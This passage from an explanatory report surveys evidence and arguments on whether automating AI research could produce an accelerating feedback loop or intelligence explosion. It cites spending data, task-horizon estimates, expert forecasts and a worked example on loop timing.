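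Naam uses data from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's survey. Data on what companies do are better evidence than people's estimates of their own speedup. But a company's spending reflects the value of AI only if the company has already adjusted to it, and that adjustment is still happening quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI grew to half of research spending, the spending method would produce an estimate as high as 0.15, which is right at the threshold.

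One extrapolation from index scores implied that in September, the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates from internal data on real work that the figure was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which supplied the newer data, describes its agents' performance as uneven.

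This is strong evidence that long horizons on tests do not carry over to everyday research. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because an agent that often fails can still save a researcher a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot. Naam also acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the evidence that could settle the point.

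Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, doubts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that people worried about AI safety should focus on this dispute. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects with or without an explosion. That could happen even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, as long as people keep adding money, chips and staff.

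### What full automation would change

Those who expect acceleration mostly agree that people still limit AI research, but they argue that this would change once AI could do all of it. An algorithm that needs 1% less computing would then let a company run about 1% more artificial researchers on the same chips. If experiments were not a bottleneck, the strength of the feedback would equal the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at about 1, and the feedback needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself. Better algorithms would also make each artificial researcher cleverer.

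The main problem with using today's figure of 0.59 to predict the future is that it describes a period when AI helped people with part of their work. It is weak evidence about a laboratory that no longer needs them. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report that earlier studies of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models found a substantial chance that the return to research is above 1. They consider both the data and the models too poor to rely on, and recommend experiments in which companies vary how much labour and computing power go into research.

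Davidson took METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate even with a fixed supply of chips. AI could take over all AI research soon without that acceleration, because the return could still be below 1. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive at real jobs.

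Forecasters had been more doubtful before most of this evidence appeared. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would become three times faster by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8%.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that an explosion in the strict sense, in which capability becomes infinite at a definite date, can happen only if the time taken to go around the loop shrinks towards zero. Suppose that training and testing a new model always takes three months, and that the first new model is 2 times better than its predecessor, the second 4 times, the third 8 times, and so on. After two years, the eighth model would be about 69 billion times better than the starting point. The growth rate would still be rising,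 but capability would never become infinite.
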